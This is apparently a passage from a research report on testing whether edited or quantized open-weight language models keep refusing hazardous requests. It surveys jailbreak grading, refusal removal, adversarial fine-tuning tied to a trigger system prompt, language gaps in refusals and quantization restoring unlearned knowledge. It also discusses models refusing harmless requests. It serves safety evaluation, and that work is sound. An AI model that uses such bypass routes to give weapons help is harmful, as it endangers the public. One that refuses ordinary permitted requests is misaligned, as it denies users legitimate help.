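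They also rated R1's reasoning separately from its final answers. The reasoning was less safe in all four tests where they compared the two.

| Test | Reasoning rated safe | Final answer rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 48.5% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 38.9% | 49.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 18.9% | 33.2% |

In the more serious cases, R1 worked through harmful details before recognising the problem and refusing. A tester of an edited copy should therefore grade both the details and the refusal, and keep the higher score.

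### Saying what a useful answer contains

A judge that rates answers as "specific" and "convincing" has to work out for itself what a useful answer to each request would contain. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that most relied on phrase searches or on a language-model judge with only general instructions. They wrote a separate guideline for each of 200 harmful questions. A guideline lists the things an answer must name and the steps it must explain, with an average of 4.3 points per question. The judge checks whether each point is present, and the score is the share of points found:

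score = points present / points in the guideline.

As a harmless example, suppose an answer to a request for a bread recipe is graded on four points: flour, yeast, letting the dough rise, and baking. An answer that mentioned only flour and baking would score 0.5, although nobody could bake a normal loaf from it. Huang, Wang and colleagues considered giving riskier points more weight but found the weights too subjective, so every point counts equally. Equal weighting makes scores for weapons hard to interpret, because a missing step may make the rest useless or may be something anybody could look up.

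With these guidelines, the most effective jailbreak scored only about 30%, although the inventors of some methods had claimed success rates above 90% on other benchmarks. Many answers that earlier judges had counted as successes were incomplete or had missed the point of the question. The guidelines also corrected cases where earlier judges had passed harmful answers as harmless because they contained safety disclaimers or an educational framing. The 30% figure may be somewhat low, however, because the judges saw only the first 512 tokens of each response, a few hundred words, so a long answer would get no credit for anything it explained later.

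*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses categories instead of a score. A judge compares each response with a reference answer and labels it as a refusal or as irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. For a value edit, these labels could be more informative than an average score. If refusals turned into incorrect answers, the edit would have made the model more willing to help but, for now, not much more dangerous. The model would be more dangerous, with no change in its refusal rate, if unhelpful answers turned into successful ones.

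Grading schemes can disagree badly with one another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several in *JailMeter*, using 330 responses from GPT-4o mini that contained no refusal phrase. Human annotators had marked a response as successful only if it showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely, clearly and on topic. StrongREJECT found only 25.71% of the successes. Its accuracy was 80.89%, but because most of the responses were failures, a judge that found no successes still reached 77.88%.

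Huang, Zhang and colleagues propose a method that first extracts the passages relevant to the original request, leaving out material the jailbreak introduced, and then judges those passages. It found 94.52% of the successes. Part of its advantage may come from using the same definition of success as the annotators. StrongREJECT produces a score between 0 and 1, so its recall also depends on the threshold the researchers chose for success. The researchers suggest that StrongREJECT's abstract criteria make judges too conservative, which is a little surprising because it instructs the judge to choose the higher score when unsure.

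The result is hard to reconcile with the close agreement that Souly and colleagues found between StrongREJECT and their labellers. The most likely reason is that their set included plain refusals, which are easy to score, while the JailMeter set kept only the difficult cases. Difficult cases matter most after a value edit. If a judge misses three-quarters of the useful answers from both the original and the edited model, a rise of eight percentage points in useful answers will look like a rise of two.

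### Whether the models know enough to help

In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreak results exaggerate how much models know about committing crimes. With various jailbreaks, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B answered nearly all AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4. But developers do not deliberately train models on reliable criminal instructions, and much of the training text on such subjects is fragmentary, outdated or wrong.

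Yan and colleagues therefore tested the models' knowledge directly, without jailbreaks. They used manuals and underground forums to write questions about drug production, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud, then posed them to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Type of question | Measure | Range across models and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Expected keywords that appeared in the answer | 17–28% |
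| Multiple choice, four options | Correct in all three trials, with the options reordered | 41–62% |
| True or false | Correct | 62–67% |

These scores are much lower than the near-total success of the jailbreaks, but the two results come from different models and different questions. Counting keywords also penalises answers that describe another workable method, and a model that declined an open question would score low however much it knew. The multiple-choice scores are better evidence of knowledge, and they are not especially low. Random guessing would get the same question right three times in a row only 1 time in 64. All four models date from 2024, so stronger ones may know considerably more.

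The finding suggests that a high attack success rate can overstate the danger of both the original and the value-edited model. It is less useful for explaining a difference between them. Training on political history is unlikely to teach a model weapons chemistry, so if the edited model gives more useful answers, it is probably withholding less of what the original model had already learned. Fully testing that knowledge requires a helpful-only model.

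### Experts and dangerous answer keys

The main objection to grading is that the grader has to know what a useful answer looks like. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that judging a bomb design takes considerable expertise, which a language-model judge may not have. Yan and colleagues found that automated judges often react to a malicious tone rather than to the facts. A reference answer would help, but for a mass-casualty weapon it would itself be catastrophic assistance. Liu, Li and colleagues, who used an automated method to get reference answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, add that such answers are slow to write by hand and that language models tend to refuse to write them. An answer key from such an old model may well be wrong about difficult subjects, and could lead a judge to mark a better answer as incorrect.

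One reply is to restrict access to the answer key. Huang, Wang and colleagues plan to release their guidelines only to people who register and receive approval. They can accept some risk of a leak because their questions and guidelines rest on material that is public or that a reader could reasonably infer. A guideline for a pathogen would be more dangerous, because it would be a short list of what an attacker most needs to get right. An institution could keep such a list secret and publish only the scores, but then outsiders could not repeat the test, and repeatability is one of the main attractions of comparing refusals on open-weight models.

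Another reply is to test on harmless tasks that have known answers. Nikolić and colleagues instructed or trained models to refuse questions in school mathematics and biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were right. If B is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before it learned to refuse them, and J is the share of its answers that were correct after a successful jailbreak, then the "jailbreak tax" is

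(B − J) / B.

The tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a fall from 90% correct to 45% is a tax of 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by as much as 92% in mathematics, even when both kinds got past the refusals nearly every time. Because the correct answers are known, the difference in usefulness can't be a mistake by a judge who lacks expertise.

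In another version, Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous objects, which triggered the refusals models had learned in ordinary safety training. They kept a problem only if the model could still solve it after the dangerous objects were replaced with things like unicorns and magic potions. This ruled out that strange wording alone had made the problem too hard.

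A tester could likewise give the original and edited models the same harmless questions in biology, chemistry and programming. This would show, at little expense and with no hazardous material, whether the edit had changed relevant abilities, but not whether the edited model applies them when someone asks about a weapon. Huang, Zhang and colleagues similarly object that the subjects in *The Jailbreak Tax* may not represent real malicious requests. Yan and colleagues tried to get closer to such requests by rewriting 50 harmful ones as 150 harmless planning tasks with a similar structure. But a harmful plan and its harmless counterpart may have the same sequence of steps and still require quite different specialist knowledge, which is a large part of the difficulty with biological weapons.

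The remaining option is to have experts read the answers. Six specialists in language-model safety reviewed the GuidedBench guidelines. Their expertise seems adequate for fraud or ordinary hacking but not for virology. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have people label 1,361 responses, less than two dollars each. Scientists who understand weapons would charge far more, and their employers or governments may restrict what they can read and report.

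Expert grading may still be manageable for a model that refuses most requests, because experts need to read only the responses that are not clear refusals and any reasoning that precedes a refusal. In the invented example, each model gave 20 answers. Experts could also compare answers from the original and edited models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and judge which would help an attacker more. This would test relative safety without anyone having to write a complete reference answer.

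Absolute safety is harder to judge this way, because the experts would also have to decide how much help is too much. That depends partly on what an attacker could find without the model. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have helped just as much. An answer can be specific, convincing and correct without adding anything to what a search engine returns.

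## The view that refusals must hold across formats, languages and jailbreaks

People who want broader testing argue that a refusal in one format is evidence only about that format. If testers ask every question in English through one program and the model refuses them all, graders have no answers to assess, and the test doesn't show how the model would treat a Swahili speaker or someone running a compressed copy on a laptop. Supporters of broader testing would still compare the original and edited models and grade the answers where possible, but they would repeat the work under each condition in which people are likely to use the model.

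On this view, the edited model has to meet both the absolute and the relative standard under every condition on the tester's list, because an average over conditions can hide a large failure in one of them. If an edit raises the failure rate from 2% to 32% in one of ten languages and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average rises by only three points, but an attacker can use the language where the model fails most often.

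### What the model receives

Chat software wraps each message in a template before passing it to the model. The template's markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If a program uses the wrong template, or none, the model receives text unlike anything in its post-training. Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama 3 show how much refusals can depend on such formatting. Some templates also include the date, so they change from one day to the next. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to hold the date in Llama's template constant to make test runs comparable.

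The system prompt adds text before the user's message. A hazardous request late in a conversation also reaches the model with all the earlier messages, because the software normally resends them with each new one. Translating a request changes nearly all of its text, and developers have concentrated their safety training on English and a few other widely used languages. Compressing a model by lowering its numerical precision rounds its weights, which changes its computations but not the text it receives.

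An editor's training examples might also all be single questions in English or Chinese, with the same template, system prompt and numerical precision. Training on them makes the desired answers more likely after similar inputs, but it may change behaviour less, or differently, after other inputs.

Fine-tuning can tie behaviour to superficial features. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes models trained on explanations of why a request was unsafe. When the researchers added the same polite, neutral opening to every training response, the models refused more harmless requests than models trained on the explanations alone, apparently because they had learned to associate the opening with refusal.

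System prompts can have a much larger effect. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates other models, tested a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples that all used the same unusual system prompt. The agent found harmful behaviour in 31.33% of its tests with that prompt and 0.67% with a normal one. The fine-tuning was designed to get round the model's safeguards, so an ordinary value edit would probably not produce such a sharp contrast. But a tester who used only the normal prompt would have called the model safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that system prompts also influence safety in models fine-tuned to play characters, which is closer to what a value editor does.

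A tester should therefore test the edited model with the system prompt from the edit's training data, with the one the publisher recommends, and with no system prompt. The original model needs the same prompt in each case. Otherwise the comparison has the same flaw as Arora and colleagues' test of refusals.

The evidence on longer inputs is weaker. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a benchmark of safety questions based on law, tested prompts that included worked examples before the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far fewer questions with two examples than with one, Vicuna 7B refused more as examples were added, and most other models changed little. Because a list of examples is not a conversation, this result is a reason to test long conversations but gives little basis for predicting how models will behave in them.

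### Language

GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's English questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It refused 18.8% of the questions in Chinese, including some about Tiananmen and Hong Kong. It gave accurate historical answers in English, so lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

This contrast rests on only 16 Chinese questions, so 18.8% is three refusals, though another of Frank's tables gives four. All the Chinese questions were harsh (accusatory or provocative), while half of the English ones were milder. That difference can't account for the result, because GLM-Z1 answered all 16 harsh English questions. But if language had no effect, three refusals among the 32 harsh questions would all be to Chinese questions about 11% of the time, and four would be about 5% of the time.

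The effect of language on refusals differs between models, so a tester has to measure it in each one. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions about political figures very often in Russian, but most other models showed no clear tendency to refuse more in their home language.

For harmful requests, the differences between languages can be much larger. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MultiJail, a set of about 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. GPT-4o judged 9 of 314 English responses unsafe (3%), compared with 129 of 311 in Swahili (41%). It marked another 94 Swahili responses as invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. Of the valid Swahili responses, 59% were unsafe.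 A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, counted 8 unsafe responses in English and 133 in Swahili, so the gap does not depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

Zhang and colleagues label these responses only with the model's name, which could mean the original or their fine-tuned copy. The figures therefore show how much one model can vary between languages, but not how any training changed it. MultiJail also covers 18 kinds of harm, from hate speech and theft to weapons, and it is unclear how many of the 129 answers would help anyone cause mass casualties.

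Their main experiment does show the effect of training. They fine-tuned three models on about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, each paired with a response from OpenAI's o1-mini, which usually declined or answered cautiously. They hoped this would make the models safer, but all three gave more unsafe answers, and the increase varied by language.

| Model | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
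|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% → 9.2% | 10.2% → 13.8% | 20.2% → 20.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.9% → 16.9% | 5.6% → 24.2% | 7.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.4% | 6.1% → 7.9% | 8.0% → 14.1% |

Llama's overall increase was small enough that it could have been chance, but the other two models' increases appeared again when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training. Qwen's increase was 1.7 percentage points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese and 6.1 points in the least-resourced languages, so a tester who used only the first three languages would have missed the larger increase.

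Qwen's deterioration came partly from improved fluency. Swahili and Javanese did not appear in the training data, yet Qwen's responses in those languages became more coherent, and more of them were harmful. The original model had been safer partly because it could not produce a sensible answer. A value edit that improves a model's command of a language could also lead to more harmful responses without making the model less likely to refuse.

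The experiment is also relevant to Microsoft's approach of mixing safety examples into a value edit. Zhang and colleagues suspected that o1-mini's longer, more nuanced responses had caused some of the damage, since many discussed the harmful subject at length. When they kept only the simple refusals, the share of unsafe answers fell from 12.5% in the original model to 5.9% for Llama and from 5.7% to 4.0% for Qwen. Gemma still became less safe, rising from 5.0% to 12.0%. An editor who adds safety examples can't assume they will work and has to test the edited model in languages the examples did not cover.

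### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to reduce the memory a model needs. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight, and quantized copies often use 8 or 4. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so quantization rounds most weights to the nearest available value. Many people who download an open-weight model run a quantized copy, which someone other than the developer may have made with a single command.

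Quantization undid at least part of one well-known value edit. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. They sent the model several requests about each candidate subject and counted the subject as refused if the model declined at least half of them. They applied the search to a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, built on Llama 3.3. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit version refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit copy apologised and declined.

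A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had tested the 16-bit version during development but served the 8-bit version to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

A forum post about the finding, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers two guesses about the cause. The new behaviour may have been so brittle that small numerical errors broke it, or the edit may have moved the weights by less than the rounding step, so that rounding moved them back. *QUAIL* (2026) sets out the mathematics of the second explanation for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. With N bits, the distance between neighbouring values is

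Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and an edit changes one of them from 0.26 to 0.29. At 4 bits the step is 0.125, and both numbers round to 0.25, so the edit disappears. At 8 bits the step is about 0.008, and the two numbers stay apart.

This explanation is incomplete, because some weights start close to a rounding boundary. If starting positions are evenly spread, a change of 0.03 disappears in about three-quarters of the weights but becomes a full step of 0.125 in the rest. Rounding would then make the edit coarser and noisier rather than simply reverse it, so the guess about brittleness could still be right. The 8-bit steps are also so fine that only very small changes from Perplexity's training would vanish. Another suggestion in the discussion, that DeepSeek-R1's own training at 8 bits might help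 it revert, fits the full-size model better than this Llama-based version. Measuring how far Perplexity's training moved the weights would help decide between these explanations.

Restored censorship is not a safety problem, but quantization could affect hazard refusals in the same way. An editor who repairs those refusals with a short round of safety training makes small, late changes to the weights, and rounding might remove the repair but leave the earlier damage. Rounding might also restore hazardous knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that quantization can restore unlearned material, though larger weight changes during unlearning offer some protection. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites recovery of up to 83% of the sensitive information.

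Quantization can change refusals in either direction. Kaya compared three small models with compressed copies on 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The two Qwen models showed no significant change, and neither did Llama at 8 bits. The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

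Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect. In six copies of Llama with random errors as large as the rounding errors, compliance shifted by only about one point on average, which was indistinguishable from no change. Half of the real rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points. With that much error, the model's predictions of ordinary text had hardly changed, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the difference. A different 4-bit format left Llama's compliance roughly unchanged, so a tester can't infer from the number of bits whether refusals have survived.

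A quantized model can keep its accuracy and still refuse less often. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical questions better than any other model at 4 bits, but its refusal rate on a medical safety benchmark fell by 17.8%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) also concludes that quality scores can't replace a direct safety test. According to Kaya, that study found changes in refusal of up to 57 points.

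Averages over several models can hide large changes in individual ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused an average of 18.6% of safe prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But from 16 to 4 bits, one Qwen model's refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

A low attack success rate can also mean that compression has broken the model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested Gemma 7B on the English MultiJail requests. With four quantization methods, about 93% of its responses were safe, about the same as before quantization. A fifth method produced no unsafe responses because 99.8% of the model's output was invalid.

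R1 1776 is a reason not to treat 8-bit compression as harmless, even though none of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly and the same was true of the safe prompts in *Measurement Artifacts*. Those studies compressed models as their developers had released them, whereas R1 1776 had been through a further edit. Rager and colleagues draw the safest conclusion, that an audit has to cover the model in its final, deployed form. A publisher who offers a 16-bit version and three compressed ones should test all four files against the original model at the same precision. The publisher can also state which files the results cover, since nobody can test every copy that other people will make.

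### Choosing which conditions to test

The obvious objection is that this requires too many tests. Three templates, four system prompts, ten languages, three levels of precision, and tests with and without jailbreaks make 3 × 4 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 720 combinations. With 300 hazardous requests, each model must generate 216,000 responses, not counting repeated requests to look for rare failures.

A tester can reduce this to 18 conditions by starting from the most common set-up and changing one thing at a time. That requires 5,400 responses per model, which is manageable with an automated judge. But two changes together may have an effect that neither has alone. For example, the 4-bit Llama refused plain harmless requests about as often as the 16-bit version, and the two differed only when the requests used jailbreak wording, though Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory. Frank warns that testing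 a model along a single dimension gives false confidence.

It makes sense to test some combinations that many people will use, such as a 4-bit copy with the default template of a popular program, and some that are furthest from the edit's training data. If the edit used only English questions at 16 bits, for example, a 4-bit copy questioned in Swahili would be a good choice. The remaining combinations stay untested, so a careful publisher would list the tested ones rather than call the model safe in general.

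### Jailbreaks as a test condition

Supporters of this view hold jailbreaks constant between the two models, as they do other test conditions. An attack success rate means little unless readers know which jailbreaks produced it, because almost any model looks good against weak ones. Kaya's figure of 45.0% for the uncompressed Llama is informative when compared with the compressed copy's result on the same prompts. Alone, it would sound alarming, even though some of the prompts were mild.

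Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can look at the cases where the two models differ. Of Kaya's 400 prompts, 54 succeeded only against the 16-bit Llama and 13 only against the 4-bit copy. The difference is

(54 − 13) / 400 = 10.25%

and the prompts that both models answered, or both refused, cancel out. With separate sets of prompts, some of this difference could have come from one set being harder. A tester still needs the net figure, because individual results can change in both directions when the overall rate does not.

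A fixed public test set becomes less useful over time because developers can train on its prompts or close variations, and attackers invent methods it does not include. This is a particular problem for value edits that include safety training. WildJailbreak, the source of Kaya's 400 prompts, comes from the same research project as some of the safety data in Tulu 3, judging by the sources that Rager and colleagues cite for it. Microsoft used Tulu 3 examples in MAI-DS-R1. An editor who did the same and then tested on WildJailbreak might see a large improvement on familiar kinds of prompt but little on new ones.

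*Measurement Artifacts* argues that familiarity matters less when comparing one model with itself on the same prompts. This is reasonable for quantization, which adds no training data, but after a value edit the two models may have been trained on different prompts. Testers therefore need some jailbreaks that are not public, and have to replace them once they become widely known. They can also keep using the old public set to compare results across years.

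If testers develop new jailbreaks only against the original model, the jailbreaks will exploit that model's particular weaknesses, and even a small change in the edited model's behaviour may defeat them. The edited model would then look more robust than it is. Testers should spend equal time attacking each model and then try every jailbreak on both.

### The objection that every model fails some jailbreak

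Critics reply that a requirement to withstand jailbreaks is impossible to meet. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct hazardous request but failed 98 to 100% of the time under adversarial tests that took an attacker 15 to 150 minutes. The critics argue that if the original model fails almost every time, it makes no sense to reject an edited copy for failing as well.

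They are right that such a result is little evidence about the effect of an edit. If the original already fails 99% of the time, the edited copy can hardly fail more often. But the amount of work an attacker needs can still change a great deal. Suppose skilled testers take a median of four hours to get a useful answer from the original and five minutes to get one from the edited copy. Both models have an attack success rate of 100%, but the edit has cut the effort by a factor of 48. If the edited copy answers direct requests, an attacker needs almost no effort, and people who know nothing about jailbreaks can get the same help.

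The effort needed to break a model is harder to measure than a success rate because it depends on the testers' skill, and someone who has just broken one model will probably break its near-copy faster. Different testers should therefore start with different models, without knowing which is which. Some will run out of time before they break a model, and the results have to include their times as lower bounds, because leaving them out would make the more robust model look weaker. Effort can also be measured in money or number of attempts. With any of these measures, an attack should count as successful only if it produces a useful answer.

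For open-weight models there is also a ceiling on how much jailbreak resistance can matter. Kaya points out that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. If J is the effort of finding a jailbreak and F is the effort of removing the refusals, a capable attacker needs only the smaller of the two:

effort = min(J, F).

If F is two days, an edit that lowers J from five days to three doesn't affect this attacker, who would remove the refusals either way. Lowering J from one day to five minutes does matter, most of all for people who couldn't have removed the refusals themselves and would have given up long before the day was over.

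## The view that dangerous capability should be measured with refusals removed

Anyone who can retrain a published model's political outlook can probably retrain its refusals too. People who want capability tested with refusals removed conclude that refusals limit the danger only from users who leave the weights alone. They think the danger from users who change the weights is limited by how much the model could help if it never refused.

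Suppose a model refuses a share r of hazardous requests, and a share c of its answers would be useful if it answered them all. Someone who uses the model as released gets useful help on roughly

(1 − r) × c

of the requests, while someone who removes the refusals gets it on c. If r is 95% and c is 40%, that is 2% for the ordinary user and 40% for the person who altered the model. Further safety training might raise r to 99% and cut the ordinary user's share to 0.4%, but the person who removes the refusals would still get 40%.

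In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that the dangerous capability of OpenAI's own open-weight release should be measured with refusals removed. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker would not use that version. The paper's examples of "uncensored" models already in circulation include R1 1776, although Perplexity meant to remove only its political refusals.

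### Two versions of the model

Testers measure capability on a helpful-only model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that such a model should refuse nothing and be at least as capable as the released version on uncontroversial tasks. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals. In that case, testers have to make one.

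A label is not enough to show that a model's refusals have been removed. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models in its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" even though they still refused requests. A tester should therefore publish the helpful-only model's refusal rate. The tester should also publish its scores on harmless tasks, because if removing the refusals damaged the model, its hazard scores will understate the released version's dangerous capability.

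Bowen and colleagues want developers to report both what a model can do with its safeguards removed and how reliably it refuses with them in place, because different combinations call for different decisions. A model with no dangerous capability may be safe to publish even if it refuses very little, though weak refusals are a warning about the developer's next, more capable model. A dangerously capable model that refuses reliably may be safe to run on a company's servers but not to offer as a download. If a dangerously capable model refuses unreliably, the developer should strengthen its safeguards before releasing it in any form.

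Critics reply that one good argument for safety is enough, so a developer can show either that the model is incapable of serious harm or that it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that both results help developers and governments plan for more capable models.

People who edit a model's values often lack a baseline for either measurement. Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports and found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek-V3 and only a cursory one for Qwen2, which covered compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Someone who edits a model with so little documentation has to test the original as well as the edited version.

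### Multiple-choice and open-ended chemistry

Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated capability by giving the released models about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge related to weapons, which the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that Llama Guard marked as unsafe, and graded the responses with StrongREJECT.

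| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o have nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, but GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, o1's weights need protection and GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release. If 80% is acceptable, all four models could be released, though GPT-4o's high compliance would still be a concern for later models. Bowen and colleagues offer both cut-offs as illustrations, and the test doesn't show which is right. The compliance figures are also rough. Five answers to 39 requests is 13%, but the true rate could easily be from 5% to 27%.

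They could study refusals more directly in open-weight models. They made helpful-only versions of five Llama models and compared each with the version Meta had released. In the table, the released version's number comes before the arrow and the helpful-only version's comes after it. AdvBench is the set of general harmful instructions that Arora and colleagues also used.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended accuracy | Refusals, open-ended chemistry | Refusals, AdvBench |
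|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 23% | 15% → 5% | 74% → 8% | 98% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% → 29% | 18% → 8% | 84% → 3% | 99% → 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 52% | 18% → 15% | 80% → 8% | 99% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% → 64% | 15% → 15% | 46% → 8% | 85% → 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% → 66% | 15% → 23% | 64% → 21% | 69% → 5% |

Refusals mostly disappeared, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the released versions had kept the knowledge and were withholding it. The table also shows that a model's refusal rate on general harmful requests is a poor guide to its refusal rate on chemical ones. The released Llama 3.1 70B refused 85% of the AdvBench instructions but only 46% of the chemistry requests.

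The results for open-ended accuracy were different. A model that stops refusing should give more correct answers, but only Llama 3.3 70B did, and the two smallest models gave fewer. Bowen and colleagues trust these scores less than the multiple-choice ones. The released Llama 3.2 3B was scored as refusing 84% of the requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%, so the judge must have made mistakes.

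Even a perfect judge would probably find a gap, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest should score

k + (1 − k) / 4.

By this formula, Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 66%, can answer about 55% of the questions without guessing. Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 28%, can answer about 4%, and the 1-billion-parameter model does no better than guessing. The 55% is still far above the 70B model's open-ended accuracy, but the two tests also cover different questions, since the open-ended test includes only the 39 most alarming. Multiple-choice scores are a steadier measure of changes in knowledge, while open-ended answers are closer to what an attacker would need.

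### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make it. They worked with the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion parameters. They made one version that refused almost nothing and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

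They used four main tests for biology: multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print, two tests of finding faults in laboratory procedures, and long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. They compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

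The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. With its refusals removed and the extra training added, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, so the zero was a poor measure of the model's knowledge. On the fault-finding tests, refusals were rare, and even the specially trained model did worse than the experts.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse than o3 on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions, and its results on the long written answers were not clearly different from those of any of the other three open-weight models. Its clearest lead was on one of the fault-finding tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks,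 it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Removing refusals made no difference in cybersecurity because gpt-oss had never refused the tests, which were hacking competition problems and five simulated networks. The only comparison model was o3. Extra training slightly raised the score on professional-level competition problems, but the increase could have been due to chance, and every version scored below o3. No model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They thought this might be practical for an attacker searching published code for weaknesses, but would deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

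OpenAI researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The results for gpt-oss contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

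OpenAI was judging its own product, but it probably made its conclusion more cautious by giving the rival open-weight models no equivalent training. Wallace and colleagues may therefore have underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with models already available is a more serious problem, because a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually make very dangerous help available to everyone without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers must consider absolute risk too. Their results also describe the models of August 2025, so a publisher can't assume they hold for a newer one.

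### Lost refusals and lost ability

A value edit can weaken a model's refusals, damage its ability (as happened to Frank's Qwen model), or do both. Here is an invented example with one original model and three edited versions.

| | Refusal rate as released | Useful answers when refusals are removed | Useful help as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 40% | 2% |
| Edit A | 80% | 40% | 8% |
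| Edit B | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Edit C | 95% | 10% | 0.5% |

Edit A changed only the model's refusals, Edit C changed only its capability, and Edit B changed both, with effects that cancel out in the released model's answers. A tester who graded only those answers would think that Edit B had changed nothing and that Edit C had made the model safer. A tester who counted only refusals would miss the difference between A and B. To separate willingness from capability, a tester must compare the released edited model's refusal rate and its helpful-only version's accuracy with the same measurements for the original.

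Lost ability gives little protection, because an attacker can download the original instead. Someone willing to remove refusals can choose the more capable model, so the worst case is

max(c of the original, c of the edited model).

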